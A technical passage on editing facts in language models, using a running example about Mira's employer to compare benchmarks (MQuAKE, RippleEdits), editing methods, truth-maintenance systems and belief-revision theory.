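Systems that keep readable records can put both of Mira's employers in the prompt and instruct the model to use the newer one. MemoryAgentBench tests this ability under the name "selective forgetting". Its prompt includes the rule that facts with larger serial numbers are newer.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared models with a program that applies this rule mechanically. The program keeps the last value for each subject and relation, then answers by following up to six links. These are the results on all 800 questions:

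| System | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value program | 94.0% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Search agent with GPT-4o-mini | 62.8% | 8.5% | 35.6% |

The two models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. But when the slots are clear and the latest value should win, a short program can make the choice without a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 98 questions that the program answered correctly, and 61 of these used the longest list, which had 18,332 statements. For 496 questions, the search agent's results included every statement that the program used, but the agent answered only 262 of those questions correctly.

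On some questions, following the benchmark's own rule leads to an answer that is scored as wrong. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, but the official answer to a multi-step question that depends on this fact is New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions whose official answers the program could reach only by using overwritten statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4 percent on these questions, and some of its answers were marked wrong because it did what the prompt asked.

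An outdated fact can make a model's answers worse even when the prompt also contains the current one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of two models on 74 questions from the same benchmark, each with one older conflicting statement. One version of the prompt contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact. Both models did worse with the second version.

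This is a reason to settle the conflict over Mira's employer before the model reads anything. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that looks for conflicting records about the same person or thing between conversations, archives the older record and adds a "supersedes" link from the new one. If someone then asked about Mira's current employer, only the Lab P record would reach the prompt. The Lab N record would stay in the archive for anyone who needs her job history or has to reverse a mistaken edit.

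## Whether the rest of the model's knowledge agrees with an edit

Suppose edit 1 meets the strictest standard of locality. The model now gives Lab N as Mira's employer however anyone phrases the question, and all its other answers are unchanged. It therefore still gives Oslo as the city where she works and Lyon as the city where Lab N is. If Mira works where her lab is, those answers can't all be true.

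To make them agree, the model has to change one of them. It could go back to Lab M, which cancels the edit, or say that Lab N is in Oslo, which damages a correct fact. The sensible change is to answer "Lyon", but that breaks strict locality. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between effectiveness, locality and generalization when editors rewrite weights. Better engineering might ease that tension, but it can't achieve both strict locality and consistency, because they contradict each other.

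### A scope that includes consequences

The way out is to count the city question as in scope. Let F be the facts before the edit and F′ the facts after it, without whatever the edit replaced. Write A(x, F) for the answer to question x that follows from F. The edited model should then satisfy

f*(x) = A(x, F′) if A(x, F′) differs from A(x, F); f(x) otherwise

Locality now requires only that answers stay the same when the edit gives no reason to change them. For example, Mira's birthplace stays the same, but her city of work changes to Lyon.

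But someone still has to decide what belongs in F′. Two lookups give the city of Mira's employer, but they don't determine where she lives. If the base holds (Mira, residence, Oslo), edit 1 (Mira, employer, Lab M → Lab N) is a reason to doubt it, but the edit would be the same whether she had moved house, started commuting or arranged to work from home.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. When Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, they expect his country of residence to change too. That is a safe guess for a move from Paris to Miami, but it would be wrong for a player who moves between two London clubs.

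Their benchmark, RippleEdits, settles such cases with handwritten lists. For each relation, the team listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for computing each new answer. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles. Relations that aren't on the list have to keep their old answers. "Oslo" would count as a missed update if the list for "employer" included residence, and otherwise "Lyon" would count as a leak. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this work by building a knowledge graph around each edit and using logical rules to generate the test questions.

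### How the first benchmarks tested consequences

MQuAKE avoids most of these judgments by using only chained questions. Zhong and colleagues chose 37 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and sampled chains of two to four facts about well-known subjects. They dropped any chain with a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, then changed one or more facts in each remaining chain. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

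Each case has three phrasings of its question, and the model needs to get only one of them right. The benchmark also asks for each fact in the chain separately, which shows whether the model has lost a fact or has failed to combine the facts it knows. After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J gave every single fact correctly in 91.3 percent of cases but answered the chained question in only 7.0 percent. These are the original results for GPT-J, with the edits for one case applied at a time:

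| Editor | Edits recalled | Chained question, answered directly | Chained question, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original facts | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Writing out the steps helps because it puts "Lab N" into the text. The model then only has to recall Lab N's city, which is already stored in the base.

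RippleEdits covers more kinds of consequence. It surrounds each edit with six kinds of test, which would look like this for Mira:

| Test | Example | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | "Who works at Lab N?" | a list that includes Mira |
| From the edit to a fact about its object | "Which city is Mira's employer in?" | Lyon |
| From another subject to the edit | "Which lab does Jonas's sister work for?", if Mira is his sister | Lab N |
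| Other names for the subject | the employer question with Mira's full name | Lab N |
| Other values in the same slot | "Which other languages does Mira speak?", after an edit adds one | the languages she already spoke |
| Unaffected relations | "Where was Mira born?" | the base's answer |

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of edits. With ROME in GPT-J, the score on logical rules was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Models know more facts about popular subjects, so after an edit to one of them, more answers must change to agree with it.

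The best results came from a much simpler method, which began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact and left the model's weights unchanged. It beat ROME by an average of more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX and 29 points with LLaMA. Its failures were also less misleading. Among 200 failures with LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 71 percent and gave the old answer in 11 percent, compared with 45 and 20.5 percent for ROME.

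### Multi-step accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Scores on MQuAKE have risen a lot since 2023, but mainly for editors that train on more than the bare fact. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, let edited models write free-form answers and had another language model judge them. These are the percentages correct on questions with two, three and four steps:

| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
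|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3 / 9.0 / 3.5 | 31.3 / 18.0 / 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 / 13.5 / 5.0 | 31.3 / 20.0 / 13.5 |
| WISE (overlay) | 35.0 / 14.5 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 4.5 / 10.2 |
| CODE | 67.0 / 59.0 / 61.0 | 75.3 / 71.0 / 75.5 |
| CaKE | 69.3 / 61.0 / 72.5 | 87.8 / 80.5 / 87.5 |

CaKE fine-tunes the model on practice questions that a language model writes for each edit. CODE, the team's own method, gives the unedited model a short story that explains the change, such as why Mira left Lab M. It then trains the model to answer the same way without the story. The story can also include facts missing from the triple, such as whether Mira moved to Lyon.

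CaKE scores high but has two problems. After a batch of 90 edits, Qwen's score on MMLU fell from 72 to 39 percent. The edited model also often contradicted itself, stating the new fact and then denying it. In Qwen this happened in 29 to 45 percent of the team's tests of CaKE, compared with 4 to 6 percent for CODE. The tests included prompts that mentioned both the old and the new answer, which makes a contradiction more likely than in ordinary use.

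Li and colleagues argue that any isolated edit provokes this kind of denial. As evidence, they made an unedited Qwen begin its answer with the false fact, and it then denied the fact 95.6 percent of the time. But an unedited model should correct a false statement inserted into its answer. The contradictions in edited models are better evidence of a problem with editing.

The averages also combine two different kinds of question, as Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, points out. In "Which lab does Jonas's sister work for?", the edit is the last step, so the answer is the new object that the editor has just trained the model to produce. In "Which city is Mira's employer in?", Lab N is only a bridge to a fact the base already knew. In the test set for one model, 241 of the 300 two-step cases were of the first kind, and ordinary fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 percent of such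 cases correctly across three models. On the 213 bridge questions, with no steps written out, the results were very different:

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE scored 73 to 75 percent overall in the same study, so its practice questions seem to help very little when the answer isn't the new object itself. In 25 to 56 percent of their errors on bridge questions, fine-tuned and CaKE models answered with the bridge, which is like answering "Lab N" when asked for Mira's city.

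Shi traced the failure to the phrase that stands for the bridge, such as "Mira's employer". The model works out the second step from its internal state at the end of that phrase, mostly in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, that state is no closer to the model's normal representation of Lab N than it was before the edit. When Shi replaced only that state with the normal representation, accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions rose from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent in Qwen2.5, so the second step was still intact.

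LEGIBLE, Shi's editor, therefore adds a term to the training loss:

‖h("Mira's employer") − e(Lab N)‖² / ‖e(Lab N)‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of the phrase, and e is the base model's state when it reads "This is about Lab N". A second term keeps the state for the same phrase steady for three other people. The results show that an edit to the weights can support two-step answers without any written reasoning, but the edits also affected other facts. After LEGIBLE's edits, each model still answered correctly on only 46 to 66 percent of the neighbouring facts it had known, compared with 26 to 42 percent after fine-tuning. Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each case, so the scores don't show what happens when thousands of edits accumulate.

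In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also find that two-step questions use parts of the network that stay inactive when the model recalls a single fact. Their editor, MCircKE, finds those parts and trains only them. It answered about 50 percent of multi-step questions correctly in two sizes of GPT-2, while ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE all scored 15 percent or less. However, MCircKE seems to choose which parts to train using the same chain of facts that the test question follows, and an engineer who edits Mira's employer doesn't know which chains people will ask about.

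Cai and colleagues found that EngramEdit, an overlay, was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly, but nearly three times as accurate as the best competing editor when the model wrote out the steps. Records in the prompt are more reliable when a program controls the steps than when they are simply added to the prompt. DecKER, which plans its reasoning before it looks up any edits, scored 57.8 percent with an 8-billion-weight Llama. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that in-context edits, like weight edits, succeed on the fact itself but do much worse on multi-step questions, with a wider gap in smaller models.

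### Write the consequences or work them out later

An editor can deal with Mira's city in advance by writing "Lyon" into the model as another edit. K-Edit does this with a knowledge graph. It first writes edit 1 with MEMIT, then looks up facts about Lab N and turns each into a further edit, such as

"The city of Mira's employer is" → "Lyon"

The prompt doesn't mention Lab N, so the model has to connect the answer to Mira's employer. K-Edit treats "Mira's employer" as the subject and takes the key from the end of that phrase. It needs only two templates per relation, one for the sentence and one for the phrase, and combines them into chains of any length.

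The number of possible edits still grows quickly with each step. If the graph has 20 facts about each entity, edit 1 has 20 two-step consequences and 400 three-step ones. K-Edit writes only a sample of these.

Markowitz and colleagues tested K-Edit on 3,000 MQuAKE cases, one case at a time:

| Model and editor | Direct answer | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited, original facts | 43.4% | 42.1% |
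| GPT-J, ROME | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-J, K-Edit | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| Falcon-7B, MEMIT | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Falcon-7B, K-Edit | 11.1% | 18.4% |

K-Edit nearly doubled MEMIT's accuracy on direct answers, but still reached only a third of GPT-J's score on the original facts. The gain might have come simply from adding the facts that the test questions needed. When the team removed those facts from the added edits, the edited GPT-J still scored 11.5 percent, so about half of the gain came from edits about other facts. For example, adding the fact that Lab N's director is French may help the model find Lab N's city. The extra edits reduced locality only slightly, to 79.5 percent after 1,000 edits, compared with 80.6 percent for MEMIT.

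*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that edits the changed facts in a chain together while holding unaffected neighbours fixed. On 200 MQuAKE cases, the method scored 9.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than the next-best editor. The test required only the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

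The alternative is to store edit 1 alone and work out the city when someone asks for it. MeLLo does this by having the model draft an answer to each sub-question and check the draft against the closest stored edit. For Mira, the process runs as follows:

1. The model asks which lab Mira works for and drafts "Lab M". The closest record gives Lab N, which contradicts the draft, so the model changes its answer to Lab N.
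2. The model asks which city Lab N is in and drafts "Lyon". The closest record is still the one about Mira's employer. It doesn't contradict the draft, so the answer stays "Lyon".

MeLLo answered 38.9 percent of MQuAKE's invented cases correctly with GPT-J and 52.1 percent with GPT-3.5 when its store held the edits for only one case at a time. Accuracy fell to 14.2 and 30.9 percent when the store held the edits for all 3,000 cases, since each lookup then had more records to choose from. MeLLo with GPT-3.5 still scored 85.5 percent on real changes with every edit loaded. That test is easier than its 1,868 cases suggest, because Li and colleagues count at most 96 non-overlapping edits in it.

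Storing an edit's consequences in advance makes answers quick but covers only the questions someone anticipated. OneEdit's high scores on dependent questions, for instance, came from derived facts it had written into the model. Working out the consequences when a question is asked covers any chain of reasoning the model can break into steps, but it takes several model calls, and any of them can fail.

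### When a reason goes away

The two remedies differ most when edit 2 moves Mira to Lab P. A system that stores only her employer looks up Lab P's city, finds Quito and answers correctly. A system that also stored "Mira works in Lyon" still has that outdated fact, and may give Lab P as her employer and Lyon as her city.

Replacing consequences whenever someone edits a fact about Mira isn't enough either. If Lab N moved from Lyon to Paris while she still worked there, her stored city would still be Lyon because nobody had edited a fact about her.

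Truth-maintenance systems, which AI researchers have built since the 1970s, handle this by storing the reasons for each derived fact. After edit 1, the record would look like this:

| Number | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira's employer is Lab N | edit 1 |
| 2 | Lab N is in Lyon | base |
| 3 | Mira works in Lyon | facts 1 and 2 |

A derived fact is active only while at least one of its reasons holds. Edit 2 switches off fact 1, which removes the only reason for fact 3, so the system switches off fact 3 too. It then derives "Mira works in Quito" from edit 2 and Lab P's location. If someone rolls back edit 2, facts 1 and 3 become active again because the system kept the reasons. If Mira also taught at a university in Lyon, fact 3 would have a second reason and would stay active after edit 2.

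The reasons also have to lead back to an edit or a base fact. Suppose a system derives "Lab N employs Mira" from "Mira works for Lab N" and also has a rule for the reverse. After edit 1 is removed, each statement could still support the other, and both would stay active. A truth-maintenance system rejects such circular support.

This works well for readable records but less well for weight edits, which can't be subtracted exactly. An engineer would also have to keep a list outside the model of base facts such as Lab N's location, since the weights don't record which facts depend on which.

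### What belief revision theory adds

Philosophers have studied the same problem as belief revision. Their standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an ideal reasoner whose belief set K contains everything that follows from its beliefs. Accepting a new statement p takes two moves. The reasoner first gives up enough of K that what remains no longer implies that p is false, and then adds p and everything that follows. In symbols,

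K * p = Cn((K ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p})

Here Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, ¬p means "p is false", and K ÷ ¬p is what remains of K after the first move. The result always includes p, and it is consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p doesn't conflict with K, the reasoner keeps everything in K.

For edit 1, p is "Mira's employer is Lab N". It conflicts with her job at Lab M only because a person in this example has one employer at a time. The reasoner could drop that rule and believe she has both jobs. It could also keep "Mira works in Oslo" by giving up "Lab N is in Lyon". Logic allows all of these choices, so the theory needs a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that philosophers haven't agreed on a standard for deciding what to give up.

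Part of the difficulty comes from treating every belief in K alike. A *belief base* holds only the explicit beliefs and leaves the rest to be derived. Take two systems that both have the rule that people work in their employer's city:

- System A stores "Mira works for Lab M" and "Lab M is in Oslo".
- System B stores both of those and also "Mira works in Oslo".

Before the edit, the two bases imply the same things. After edit 1 replaces her employer, nothing in system A implies that Mira is in Oslo. System B still contains that belief explicitly, and it now conflicts with Lyon. How a system should change therefore depends both on what it believes and on which of those beliefs are explicit.

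A language model is more like system B. Its training text may have included "Mira works in Oslo" many times, and the weights don't mark that sentence as a consequence of her job. An edit that changes her job can easily leave the old location in place.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with treating model editing as belief revision. Some concern what an edit means. For example, an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could mean that both are American or that both are Canadian. An edit also usually comes without a source or evidence, so there is no basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

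The tests also have problems. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Benchmarks also mostly replace true facts with false ones, whereas people usually edit a model to correct a mistake.

The last group concerns whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model may imitate many different writers, and an edit might change its output for only some of them. There is also no obvious reason why a few steps of training on "Mira works for Lab N" should make the model sensibly revise everything else. A model also expresses confidence in words and in the probabilities of its answers, and an edit may change one without the other.

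To get exact right answers, the team built an artificial world from Wikidata facts and compared an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This reasoner holds degrees of belief and treats each edit as evidence. It counts how often each object has appeared for a slot and adds one to every count. Suppose only Labs M, N and P exist, and the training text has placed Mira at Lab M seven times. The adjusted counts are 8, 1 and 1. If edit 1 counts as n new sightings of Lab N, the probability of Lab N becomes

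(1 + n) / (10 + n)

It takes 170 sightings to reach 95 percent. The probability of Lab M is then 8/180, or about 4 percent.

The reasoner can now estimate where Mira lives by averaging over her possible employers:

P(home) = Σ P(home | employer) · P(employer)

Suppose 80 percent of Lab N's staff live in Lyon and 10 percent in Oslo, while 90 percent of Lab M's staff live in Oslo. If nobody else lives in either city, the probability that Mira lives in Lyon is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent, and the probability that she lives in Oslo is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.044 × 0.9, or about 13.5 percent. The edit changes the odds that she moved but doesn't settle whether she did. This calculation leaves out any direct evidence about where Mira lives. That is right in the team's artificial world, where such facts depend only on the related property, but wrong for a real person when such evidence exists, such as her having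 just bought a flat in Oslo.

Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of text about this world, which contained 100,000 basic facts. They then edited it by fine-tuning a small set of added weights and ran 5,000 test cases. These are its rates of agreement with the ideal reasoner's most probable answer, for cases in which the edit should also change a second fact about the subject:

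| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The second fact, such as occupation after a change of university | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |

In the worked example, the ideal reasoner changed the occupation, but the model did not. If the model generally kept its old answers, it would have scored nearly full marks on a strict locality test for the same behaviour that scored 1 percent here.

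The model also failed simple checks of logic, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, but it failed them before any edit too, so editing didn't cause the problem. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small and that a larger one might do better, and they tested only one editing method. Their result shows how badly an edit can fail to carry over to its probable consequences, which MQuAKE doesn't test, but it isn't an estimate for current models.

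### How much consistency is enough

Few people who edit a model need an ideal reasoner. Hase and colleagues warn against "coherence at all cost", since a system that puts all its effort into reconciling its beliefs has none left for other work. People usually think about a surprising fact for a while and then carry on. The researchers also raise the possibility that language models are more like databases than agents, in which case keeping the facts consistent is the developers' job.

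This suggests a more modest standard, in which the owner lists the consequences that matter and writes a rule for each. For a staff directory, a change of employer should update the city of work and both labs' staff lists. It should also mark the home address for checking, because neither "Oslo" nor "Lyon" can be assumed correct. RippleEdits' lists of dependent relations already work much like this, but they include no way to mark an answer as uncertain. The best response to a question about where Mira lives now would be to decline to answer, which Cohen and colleagues count as a failure.

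A short list is also easier to test than general rationality, and a program can apply it to readable records without relying on the model's reasoning. But the list can miss questions that nobody planned for. For example, a payroll clerk may want to know which country should tax Mira's salary after she moves from Oslo to Lyon, and a list written for a staff directory would probably not cover that.
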